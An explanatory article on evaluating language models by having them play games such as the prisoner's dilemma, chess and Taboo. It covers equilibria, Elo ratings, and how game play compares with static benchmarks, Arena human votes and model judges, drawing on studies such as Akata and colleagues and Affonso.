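# Evaluating Language Models by Having Them Play Games Against Each Other

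## Basic concepts: games, equilibria and ratings

A language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and produces another text in reply. Researchers usually evaluate language models with static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and score the models' answers against stored ones. A growing number of researchers instead have models play games against each other, such as chess, poker, bargaining games and the small games used in experimental economics. The models choose moves, software applies the rules, and the outcome of the game determines the score.

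The method is older than language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes how Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs in the early 1980s and had each program play a simple game hundreds of times against every other program and against a copy of itself. Tests of language models still use much of this design and its vocabulary. In a round robin tournament, every entrant plays every other. Self-play means games between copies of the same player, and cross-play means games between different players.

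### The parts of a game

A game has players, a set of actions open to each player, and payoffs, the numbers the players receive at the end of a game or round. Axelrod's programs played the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. In the usual version the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

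| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, put this game, with these numbers, to 25 language models.

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives Row more either way (in game theory, it "strictly dominates" cooperating), and the same reasoning holds for Column. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

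Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If both players cooperate, either one gains 2 by switching to defection. If only one cooperates, that player gains 1 by switching. If both defect (the bottom right cell), a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Randomizing adds no other equilibrium, because any chance of cooperating lowers a player's own expected payoff.

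A strategy specifies what a player does in every situation the game can reach. In a two-round prisoner's dilemma, a strategy needs an opening move plus a response to each of the four possible first-round results. That is five binary choices, or 32 possible strategies. With three rounds there are 21 choices and more than two million strategies. An evaluator therefore never observes a model's whole strategy, only its moves in the situations that came up. Opponents with fixed, known rules are useful for this reason, because they can steer the model into chosen situations. Affonso used 13 such opponents for this game, including a program that always defects and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

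Strategies can also involve chance. In matching pennies, one player, the matcher, wins a point from the other if their two hidden coins match and loses a point if they don't. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. A matcher who plays heads 60% of the time loses 0.2 points per round, on average, to an opponent who always plays tails. This loss is the strategy's exploitability, the amount a best-responding opponent could gain against it.

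Games also differ in what the players know. Chess is a game of perfect information because both sides see the whole position and every past move. Poker has imperfect information because each player holds private cards. The prisoner's dilemma also has imperfect information because neither player knows the other's current move when choosing.

### Conflict and common interest

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Matching pennies fits this exactly, and so do chess and two-player poker without a house fee. At the other end are cooperative games, where the players' interests coincide. One of Affonso's games pays both players if they settle on the same option without talking, and the only difficulty is guessing what the other will find obvious. (Game theorists also use "cooperative game" for something else, the study of coalitions and what each member adds to them.)

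Most of the games that interest economists have mixed motives, with some shared interest and some conflict. Examples include the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If both choose the stag, they get 4 each, but a hunter who chooses it alone gets nothing. A hunter who chooses the hare gets 3 if the other chose the stag and 2 if the other also chose the hare. Both "stag, stag" and "hare, hare" are equilibria, and the stag is the better choice only if the partner chooses it with probability above two thirds. An instruction to play the equilibrium therefore doesn't determine which action to take, and a model that picks the hare may be reasoning well about a partner that might not choose the stag.

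### Moving in turn, and moving again

The games so far have been one-shot, meaning that the players choose once, simultaneously, and the game ends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* calls games with simultaneous choices static and games with a set order of moves dynamic. A matrix suits static games, but a tree of possible moves is clearer for sequential games, in which players take turns.

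Making the prisoner's dilemma sequential doesn't lead to cooperation. Suppose Row moves first and Column sees the move. If Row cooperates, Column gets 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting, so Column defects and Row gets 0. If Row defects, Column gets 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so Column defects and Row gets 1. Row can work this out beforehand, and so defects. Reasoning like this, from the last move back to the first, is called backward induction.

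The same reasoning applies to a repeated game, in which the players play the same game for several rounds and see what happened in earlier ones. Suppose both players know that there will be ten rounds. In round ten there are no later rounds to influence, so they play it as a one-shot game and defect. In round nine they know that they will both defect in round ten whatever they do now, so they have no reason to cooperate and defect again. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Each player ends with 10 points, compared with 30 for ten rounds of mutual cooperation.

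Strictly, the argument shows that constant defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that the players' strategies remain best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including those it never reaches. The argument also depends heavily on what the players believe about each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a slight suspicion that the other player might not always defect can make frequent cooperation rational. People in long games of fixed length behave much as they do when the length is open, except in the last few rounds. Affonso's prompts state the number of rounds, so theory predicts no cooperation, but many of the models cooperate anyway, at very different rates.

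It would be a mistake to mark them down for that automatically. Against tit-for-tat over ten rounds, a player who always defects scores 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. A player who always cooperates scores 30, and one who cooperates nine times and defects at the end scores 32. Equilibrium play is a best reply to other equilibrium players, but it can score poorly against anyone else. Axelrod's tournaments also illustrate how a strategy's results depend on its opponents. Tit-for-tat won both, but it finished fourteenth of fifty in a rerun some twenty years later with similar rules and different entrants.

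### When cooperation can last

Backward induction needs a last round to start from. Suppose instead that after every round the game continues with probability $p$, sometimes called the shadow of the future. Suppose also that both players use grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects, then defecting forever. Would either player gain by defecting first?

A player who stays loyal expects 3 points now, 3 more with probability $p$, 3 more with probability $p^2$, and so on:

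$$3 + 3p + 3p^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-p}.$$

A player who betrays gets 5 once. From then on the opponent always defects, and the best available reply is to defect as well, for 1 point a round:

$$5 + p + p^2 + \dots = 5 + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Loyalty is at least as good when $\frac{3}{1-p} \ge 5 + \frac{p}{1-p}$. Multiplying by $1-p$ gives $3 \ge 5 - 4p$, so

$$p \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Waiting to betray later doesn't change the result, since the player faces the same comparison in each round. At the threshold, the game lasts only two rounds on average. With $p = 0.9$, loyalty earns 30 points on average and betrayal earns 14. With $p = 0.2$, betrayal is better, earning 5.25 points to loyalty's 3.75.

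In general, the threshold is the gain from betraying once divided by the gap between the betrayal payoff and the mutual-defection payoff, here $(5-3)/(5-1)$. One of Affonso's variants raises the top payoff from 5 to 7, which lifts the threshold to two thirds. Players who take turns exploiting each other then average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. A "mild" variant lowers the top payoff to 4 but raises the mutual-defection payoff to 2. Its threshold is still one half, because the temptation to betray and the punishment for it are both weaker.

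The threshold also depends on the punishing strategy. Tit-for-tat returns to cooperation as soon as the opponent cooperates, so an opponent can alternate between defecting and cooperating and collect 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. This is no better than steady cooperation only if $p$ is at least two thirds. Even above the threshold, cooperation is not the only equilibrium. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at every value of $p$, and many patterns in between are also equilibria when $p$ is high enough. Theory therefore no longer identifies one right way to play once the length of the game is open, and an evaluator who hides the number of rounds sets a different problem from one who states it.

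### One turn of an evaluation

In round seven of the ten-round prisoner's dilemma that Affonso ran, for example, the state of the game is a short record: both players cooperated in rounds one to four, then the opponent defected twice while the model kept cooperating. The model has 12 points and the opponent has 22.

The harness is the software that turns a game state into a prompt and a model's reply into a move. The prompt gives the rules and payoffs, then the history round by round, and finally asks for a choice. The choices have neutral names, such as Option J and Option F, because loaded names like "cooperate" and "defect" could sway the answer. Affonso drew the letters at random from six pairs and shuffled the order of the options.

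The model replies with text, often some reasoning and then a choice. The harness finds the choice ("Option J"), translates it back into a move (cooperate), and combines it with the opponent's move. If the opponent defects again, the model scores 0 and the opponent 5, bringing their totals to 12 and 27. The updated totals and history form the new state, which the harness uses to write the prompt for round eight.

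Chess adds the possibility of an illegal move. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, describe a platform on which models play chess, poker and the social deduction game Werewolf. On each chess turn, the prompt contains the position in a standard one-line code, the moves so far and the model's color, with an instruction to reason step by step and finish with "Final Answer:" and a move. In one late endgame they print, White has only a king on h3, and Black, to move, has a king on f3, a rook on f5 and a pawn on b5. If Black's reply ends in "Rh5", the harness reads a rook move to h5, the rules engine accepts it, and the new state is checkmate. Black scores 1 and White 0. (A draw is worth 0.5 to each.)

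If the reply had named an illegal move, the harness would have reported that the move was not legal and prompted the model again, without listing the legal moves or explaining the error. The model loses the game after a fourth failed attempt.

### What is under test

The agent that earns a score combines a model, prompt, settings and harness, and changing any of them can change the result. For most purposes, it's still fine to say that the model won or lost.

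Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues included the list of past moves alongside the position code in the chess prompt because some earlier models had trouble reading the code. With the code alone, those models would presumably have made more illegal moves and appeared worse at chess. The prompt also includes an instruction to play the strongest move, since a model could otherwise reasonably assume the game was friendly. The poker instructions, which professional players helped write, are more detailed. They direct the model to maximize expected winnings, start from equilibrium play, and depart from it to exploit an opponent's habits.

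Settings include the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Affonso fixed it at 1.0 for every model, so the same prompt can produce different moves. The agent is therefore in effect playing a mixed strategy, whether or not it reasons about one. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues kept each provider's default settings. Claude Opus 4.5 appears in both studies, but it counts as a different agent in each.

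The harness also sets the penalty for a bad reply. In chess, repeated illegal moves lose the game, while in *Game Arena*'s poker a second illegal action in a row becomes a check or a fold. A model that reasons well but formats its answers badly would be penalized much more under the chess rule.

### From results to ratings

In a mixed-motive game, the natural score is the average payoff. Counting wins would be misleading because a program can win with a low score. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a program that always defects beats tit-for-tat by 14 points to 9, while two copies of tit-for-tat draw with 30 points each. In zero-sum games such as chess, the only results are wins, losses and draws, and evaluators need a way to turn a table of these results into a ranking.

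The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player $i$ a single strength $\theta_i$ and derives win probabilities from differences in strength:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}.$$

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. The main assumption is that odds multiply, so if A beats B at odds of ten to one and B beats C at ten to one, A should beat C at a hundred to one.

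An Elo rating expresses the same strengths in friendlier units. Set $R_i = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\theta_i$, plus any constant, and the formula becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}},$$

so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, or a win probability of about 91%. In its traditional form, Elo adjusts a rating after each game by $K(S - E)$, where $S$ is the actual score, $E$ the score the formula predicted and $K$ a chosen step size. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues fit all the chess results at once, which means the order of the games has no effect.

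In their chess tournament Gemini 3 Pro Preview has a rating of 1325 and o3 a rating of 1009. The gap is 316 points, and

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-316/400}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + 0.162} \approx 0.86.$$

Since a draw counts as half a win, 0.86 is strictly an expected score per game. Each pair played 40 games, so the predicted result is about 34 points for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 6 for o3. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, at 1297, is only 28 rating points behind the leader, which gives the leader an expected score of 0.54, close to the 0.5 of an even match.

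Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because the researchers set the weakest entrant, DeepSeek V3.2, to zero. A rating of 1325 therefore can't be read as a human player's 1325. The largest gaps should also be treated with some caution. A lead of 1325 points implies odds of roughly 2,000 to 1, which nobody can check in 40 games. The estimate depends mostly on games against opponents of intermediate strength and on the assumption that odds multiply, which fails when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

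## How game play differs in design from answer keys, human votes and model judges

In chess, the rules determine who won. Among the other common ways of evaluating language models, static benchmarks score a model's output with an answer key, preference platforms ask people which of two answers they prefer, and model-judged tests ask another language model the same question.

| | Answer key | Human votes | Model judge | Game play |
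|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of the score** | Answers that match the stored ones | Preferences between two answers | Another model's marks or preferences | The result or payoff under the rules |
| **What stays fixed** | Questions and answers | The voting procedure | Usually the prompts, the judge and its instructions | The rules and the harness |
| **Who or what judges** | Software | Visitors to a website | A language model | Software that applies the rules |
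| **How it goes stale** | Questions leak into training data, or top models bunch near full marks | Voters' standards shift, and developers tune models to voters' tastes | Developers tune models to the judge's tastes | Opponents become too weak, or top models reach the maximum score |
| **Main cost** | Writing the questions | Collecting many thousands of votes | Running the judge on every answer | Playing many games, each with many turns |
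| **Absolute or relative score** | Absolute | Relative | Either | Either |

A score of 85% on a fixed test means the same thing after a new model arrives, but a rating, like those in *Game Arena*'s chess tournament, only shows how a model compares with the other entrants. Points won against fixed programs, such as tit-for-tat, also keep their meaning because the programs don't change.

### Answer keys

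Static benchmarks have two familiar problems, contamination and saturation. A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training text included the test questions or their answers. Many benchmarks are public and developers train models on huge amounts of web text, so a model may recall an answer that it couldn't have worked out. Saturation occurs when most models score close to the maximum, so the test can no longer distinguish between them.

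One way to check for contamination is to blank out part of a question and see whether a model can restore it. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested six models this way on 1,000 questions at a time, giving each model three attempts. On average, the models restored 124 and 109 questions from two public sets of Chinese exam questions, and 82 from the researchers' own private set, also in Chinese. The private set serves as a baseline because models can restore some text by guessing. The higher public averages suggest that the models had seen some of those questions, although o3-mini restored more questions from the private set than from either public one.

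Zhang and colleagues also blame contamination for differences between their ranking and that of C-Eval, one of the public tests, but the evidence for this is weaker. DeepSeek-V3 restored more C-Eval questions than Doubao-1.5-Pro did, yet DeepSeek-V3 ranks two places lower on C-Eval than on the private test, and Doubao-1.5-Pro ranks two places higher.

Their private test is itself close to saturation, with five models scoring between 90.3 and 91.2 out of 100. With 1,000 questions marked right or wrong, a score near 90 would have a standard error of about one point from sampling alone, so the order of those five means little.

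### Human votes

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. A visitor to its website types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one of the answers, a tie or "both are bad," and only then learns the models' names. Arena treats each vote as the result of a match, with a tie as half a win for each side, and fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the results. It scores votes the way chess scores games, but the models don't play against each other. Neither model sees the other's answer, and the visitor's preference decides the winner, rather than a rule such as checkmate.

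Visitors to a voting site bring new prompts every day, about things they want to know, and nobody has to write an answer key. But their votes compare models much better than they measure quality. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. Individual voters, tracked by network address, also became harsher over time, so a change in who visited the site can't fully explain the rise.

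Voters can also reward the wrong things. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that preference votes favor answers that seem helpful and do little to enforce accuracy, honesty or safety. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer is poorly placed to spot a confident mistake. Length and formatting matter too, and Arena offers a correction called style control. In a simplified version with only length, the log-odds of a win become

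$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \theta_i - \theta_j + \gamma(\ell_i - \ell_j),$$

where $\ell$ is the length of an answer and $\gamma$ measures how much voters favor longer ones. The strengths $\theta$ then compare the models as if their answers were equally long. The correction can't distinguish padding from useful detail, however, so it may also penalize a model whose answers are long for good reason.

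The best-known criticism of Arena concerns private testing. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that a few companies could enter many unreleased versions of a model at once and then publish only the best one's score. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 such versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with both.)

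Choosing the best score inflates it even when the versions are identical. Suppose a company enters $N$ copies of a model with true rating $R$, and copy $k$ receives the estimate $\hat R_k = R + \varepsilon_k$, where $\varepsilon_k$ is random error from the limited number of votes. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest is too high:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat R_1, \dots, \hat R_N)] > R.$$

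With ten copies and a standard error of 10 points, the winner would be rated about 15 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tried this on the site with two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052. Four other models had ratings between those two.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals for the two copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. This is true, but a company that publishes only its best result exploits that noise. LMArena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues' simulations put the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena answered that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimated that the gain is about 11 points after 50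 tests and 3,000 votes and shrinks toward zero as new votes come in.

Part of this disagreement is about what to count. In the simulations, the versions can differ in true strength, so the gain includes the benefit of finding a better model. LMArena considers that a good use of the site and says any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs, and they object that a company can select for what LMArena's voters like. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, complained that LMArena's first reply had not addressed cherry-picking, and that the public could have learned from the hidden scores how well the companies were doing. LMArena later promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until the model received 2,000 fresh votes.

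Companies also learn from the prompts that Arena sends to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) shared 29.7%. They also trained versions of a model on different amounts of Arena data. Raising Arena's share of the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test of 500 Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is judged by a model, not by human voters. So the experiment shows that developers can train for Arena's kind of prompt, a risk that *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also raises, but not how many rating points they would gain when people vote.

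When the top models are closely rated, a few votes can decide which one ranks first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing two votes from one Arena dataset, or 0.003% of the total, moved GPT-4-0125-preview into first place ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much weaker model. The Bradley–Terry model assigns such upsets a very low probability, so each one lowers the loser's rating sharply. Duplicated prompts can also distort the ratings.

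A single rating per model also predicts results less accurately when two models are closely related. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against shared opponents imply only 60.3%. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues found the same pattern across 1.8 million votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026). They attribute it to similar answers differing in only a few details, which makes the better one easier to pick, whereas choosing between very different answers is more a matter of taste. Correcting for this hardly changes the leaderboard order. The correction matters mainly to developers who want to know how often a new version beats the old one.

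Arena now sells detailed evaluations based on its users' feedback to many of the developers it ranks, and investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

### Model judges

A model judge can choose the better of two answers in seconds, on any prompt the evaluator chooses. Strong models agree with people's preferences about as often as people agree with each other, but earlier studies cited by Bakshi and colleagues found that model judges favor answers of particular lengths and in particular positions. To address the position bias, evaluators can simply show each pair of answers in both orders, but length bias is harder to correct. Human and model judges both tend to favor long answers, which is one reason Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues turned to games, where a wordy explanation doesn't improve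 a chess move.

Model judges also tend to favor their own answers. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had six models from OpenAI and Anthropic rank each other's anonymous answers along with their own. On a set of general questions, all six ranked themselves better than the other models ranked them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave itself an average rank of 3.0 (1 is best), while the other five gave it 3.9. On math questions, though, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked itself worse (3.2) than the others did (2.6).

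A common way to save money is to have the judge compare every model with one fixed opponent, called an anchor, instead of comparing all pairs. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compares rankings from twelve anchors with Arena's ranking from human votes. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau ranged from 0.43 to 0.54, which means the judge's rankings put roughly 71% to 77% of pairs in the same order as Arena's, compared with 50% expected by chance.

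### Two meanings of "game-theoretic evaluation"

The phrase "game-theoretic evaluation" can describe two different methods. In one, models play games and their moves determine the score. In the other, models judge each other's answers to ordinary questions, and the evaluator combines the judgments with a rule from voting theory. Gao and colleagues use the phrase in the second sense. They treat each judge's preferences as fixed and leave incentives and strategic behavior to future work, so their method doesn't test whether a model can anticipate an opponent.

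For each question, all six models write an answer, and each model then ranks the six answers, which are shown in random order without names. The Kemeny–Young rule combines the rankings by picking the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements, summed across the judges. Suppose three judges rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and A-C-B. The order A-B-C disagrees with the second judge on two pairs and with the third on one, three in total. Every other order has at least four disagreements, so A-B-C is the consensus.

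Gao and colleagues then averaged the consensus rankings over each set of questions and compared the results with Arena's ranking. Of the 15 pairs that six models make, the consensus put 14 in Arena's order on GSM8K (a set of grade-school math problems), 14 on creative writing and 11 on a Chinese exam. Ranking the models by accuracy on GSM8K gave a correlation of only 0.32 with Arena's ranking, compared with 0.94 for the consensus (1 would be a perfect match). On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, accuracy did slightly better than the consensus, with a correlation of 0.93 compared with 0.92.

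The agreement is much weaker on single questions. On the general set, the median correlation was 0.57 for the consensus and 0.37 for the best individual judge, and for a quarter of the questions the consensus correlated negatively with the human ranking. Some of this is expected, because a model that is weaker overall can still write the best answer to a particular question. Leaving out the judges' rankings of themselves usually moved a model by less than 0.15 of a place, so pooling seems to dilute self-preference.

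These results are weak evidence against answer keys. If all six models solve nearly every problem in GSM8K, their accuracy scores barely help rank them, which could explain a low correlation. Arena is also an odd standard for math, where a popular answer can be wrong. The study does show that a panel of models can predict human preferences fairly well without new votes, at least for six models from 2024.

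### Dialogue games as a third paradigm

In *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025) divide the usual tests into reference-based evaluation, which relies on answer keys, and preference-based evaluation, which relies on votes. They argue that answer keys give the evaluator control over the task but little interaction, while the reverse is true of Arena. Their third paradigm, the dialogue game, is meant to offer both control and interaction. The evaluator sets the rules and the starting situation, and the players use language to reach a goal, usually over several turns.

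The group's software, clembench, has run such games since 2023. In one of them, Taboo, a player describes a word such as "ugly" without using it or the related words "displeasing," "despicable" and "unattractive," and a second player gets three guesses. The same model plays both parts. A program called the Game Master sends the describer its instructions, checks each clue for forbidden words and passes it to the guesser. In one game, Llama 3.1 405B's first clue was "Something that is not pleasing to the eye, often making a bad impression," and the guesser answered "eyesore," so the describer had to try again.

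In *clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023), a correct guess in Taboo on attempt $n$ earns $100/n$ points, so a correct second guess is worth 50. If a player keeps breaking the format rules, the Game Master abandons the game. The overall score is the average quality of the finished games multiplied by the share that finished, so a model with a quality of 80 that finishes 90% of its games gets 72. Reporting the two numbers separately shows whether a model plays badly or just can't follow the instructions. But the score belongs to a pair of players, so a poor result in Taboo doesn't show whether the describer or the guesser was at fault.

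The designers call the method reference-free because nobody has to write reference answers, although the target word still serves as a key for the final guess. The clues can take any form, and changing the word makes a new test. *clembench2024* (Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues, 2024) replaced all the words, images and other material and compared the new ranking of 19 models with the old one. Kendall's tau was 0.71, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of about 86% of model pairs. The group had also corrected some scoring rules between the two runs, so the new material may not account for all of the change in ranking.

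Beyer and colleagues also found that clembench's ranking agreed more with Arena's (a tau of 0.65 over 30 shared models) than with that of HELM, a collection of static benchmarks (0.39 over 18). They conclude that self-play measures some of what people notice in conversation, without involving people. This is plausible, but the two comparisons cover different models, and 18 is a small sample.

Cooperative games with a maximum score can still saturate, as question sets do. The researchers averaged 86.9 when they played four of the games themselves. By 2025 the best model on the leaderboard, o3-mini, averaged 82.2 on the same four, according to Schlangen and colleagues. A competitive game gets harder as the opponents improve, which is Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' main argument for head-to-head play.

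### The case for supervised tests

Head-to-head play takes a lot of computation. The poker tournament in *Game Arena* had ten models in 45 pairings, which played 900,000 hands in total. An eleventh model would need ten more pairings and another 200,000 hands. Adding a model to an answer-key test takes one pass through the questions, and anyone who has the questions can repeat it. Self-play falls in between. Running a 70-billion-parameter model through all 817 text games in the 2025 version of clembench took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors.

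Supervised tests can also target a specific skill. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 9.4 out of 10 in economics and 8.1 in literature. It is harder to tell why a model lost a game, and a game score may not measure the skill its designers had in mind. Schlangen and colleagues cite a study that found games better than static tests at distinguishing between models but still recommends using both.

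A supervised test can also use new questions each time. For LLMEval-Fair, Zhang and colleagues collected about 78,000 questions from Chinese university exams and expanded them to more than 220,000, partly by turning multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank ones. Each evaluation draws a new set of 1,000, with about 100 from each of ten disciplines. The system withholds the answers and never gives a model the same question twice. Because some draws are harder than others, the researchers also express each score as a percentage of the leading model's, so even this test has a partly relative scale. The order of the models they checked stayed the same when they redrew the questions in samples of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000.

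GPT-4o marks the answers from 0 to 3, mainly for correctness. Its marks agreed closely with those of human experts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two other judges, from ByteDance and Google, ranked the models similarly, and none of the three noticeably favored its own developer's models. A judge may have less room for bias when it checks facts than when it chooses the answer it prefers.

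The researchers have since published all 220,000 questions for others to use, which means developers can now train models on them. How well the test resists contamination now depends on how quickly the researchers add new questions.

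## Controlled experiments with repeated games

In a controlled experiment, researchers change one feature of a game and hold the rest fixed, so they can tell what caused any change in the moves. Small repeated games suit this well because their payoffs are known exactly, their equilibria can be worked out by hand, and they are cheap to run. Affonso's 51,906 games cost about $1,950 in total.

The prompts usually have neutral option labels and include the full history of the game. The model keeps no memory between calls, so that history is its only source of information about the opponent.

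The choice of opponent determines what a game can show. A fixed program such as tit-for-tat applies the same rule to every model, so differences between the models' moves come from the models or from chance. Self-play tests whether a model's way of playing works when both sides use it. Cross-play tests how well a model plays with partners unlike itself, but its score then depends on which other models are included. Human opponents have habits, such as taking turns, that a set of programs may lack.

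### The starting point: GPT-4 and its contemporaries

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) used all four kinds of opponent. The journal received the paper in December 2023, and the five models tested (GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models) date from 2022 and 2023. The models answered with a single letter and could not reason in writing first. The researchers left out several smaller models, such as Falcon and MPT, because these picked whichever option came first more than 95% of the time.

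The five models played 144 different two-player games, each with two options per player and ten rounds. A model's score was its points divided by the most it could have earned if both players had played for its benefit. GPT-4 did best overall, at 0.854. It scored 0.992 in games where one outcome is best for both players, 0.871 in the prisoner's dilemma family, and 0.798 in games where the players want to match but prefer different options. This measure favors exploitation, because a full score in the prisoner's dilemma requires defecting in every round against an opponent who always cooperates.

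In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Akata and colleagues studied most closely, mutual cooperation pays 8 points each, mutual defection pays 5 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other player gets 0. One of the programs defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated once, then defected for the rest of the game and finished with 90 points, when cooperating in every round would have earned 72. Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 unforgiving and selfish, but it wasn't simply maximizing its points. Against a program that always cooperates, it cooperated in all ten rounds for 80 points, when constant defection would have earned 100. Both results fit grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. GPT-4 did start to cooperate again after a defection when the prompt mentioned that other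 players sometimes make mistakes.

GPT-4's inflexibility hurt its score more in the battle of the sexes, a coordination game. Two players get 10 and 7 points if both choose football, 7 and 10 if both choose ballet, and nothing if they choose differently. People often solve this by taking turns. Against a program that alternated between the options, GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time. The two matched in half the rounds, so GPT-4 scored 50 points instead of the 85 it would have scored by alternating in step with the program.

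However, GPT-4 correctly predicted the program's next move from round five onward when the researchers asked it to, and from round three when the prompt presented it as an observer. When they had it predict the program's move before choosing its own, it started alternating in round five. So its original failure was in not using the prediction to choose a move, which its score alone couldn't have shown.

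The researchers also had 195 people play both games against GPT-4, either with or without the prediction step. Participants weren't told whether their opponent was a person or a machine. With the prediction step, pairs chose the same option more often in the battle of the sexes, and the people scored higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores showed no clear change. People were also more likely to think the version with the prediction step was human. No participant played another person, so the experiment doesn't show how either version compares with a human partner.

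### Twenty-five models and thirty-eight games

Affonso's dataset extends the method to models from early 2026 and to 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and trust games. It contains 826,990 decisions by 25 models from seven developers. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, themselves and fixed programs, with five trials for each pairing in each game. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only fixed programs, with one trial each.

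The models differed little in how well they coordinated. Their choices matched the other player's 62% to 85% of the time, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.06. The measure may account for some of this similarity, since one of the six coordination games is matching pennies, where equilibrium play produces a match half the time regardless of the players' ability. The models also varied little in how competitively they bid in auctions.

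Cooperation rates varied far more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates cover ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

The two ends of this range come from different sets of opponents, which matters for models that return what they receive. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% after a defection. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which is in the cheaper group, the rates were 68.5% and 5.1%. But Opus 4.6's opponents cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, and Haiku 4.5's in only 50%. With Opus 4.6's mix of opponents, Haiku 4.5's habits would give a cooperation rate of about

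$$0.72 \times 68.5\% + 0.28 \times 5.1\% \approx 51\%,$$

compared with 37% for its actual mix by the same calculation. That would close a little under half of the gap between the two models. The correction is rough, because a model's own moves affect how often an opponent like tit-for-tat cooperates. GPT-5 Nano is a clearer case. It cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated, so friendlier opponents would hardly have changed its score.

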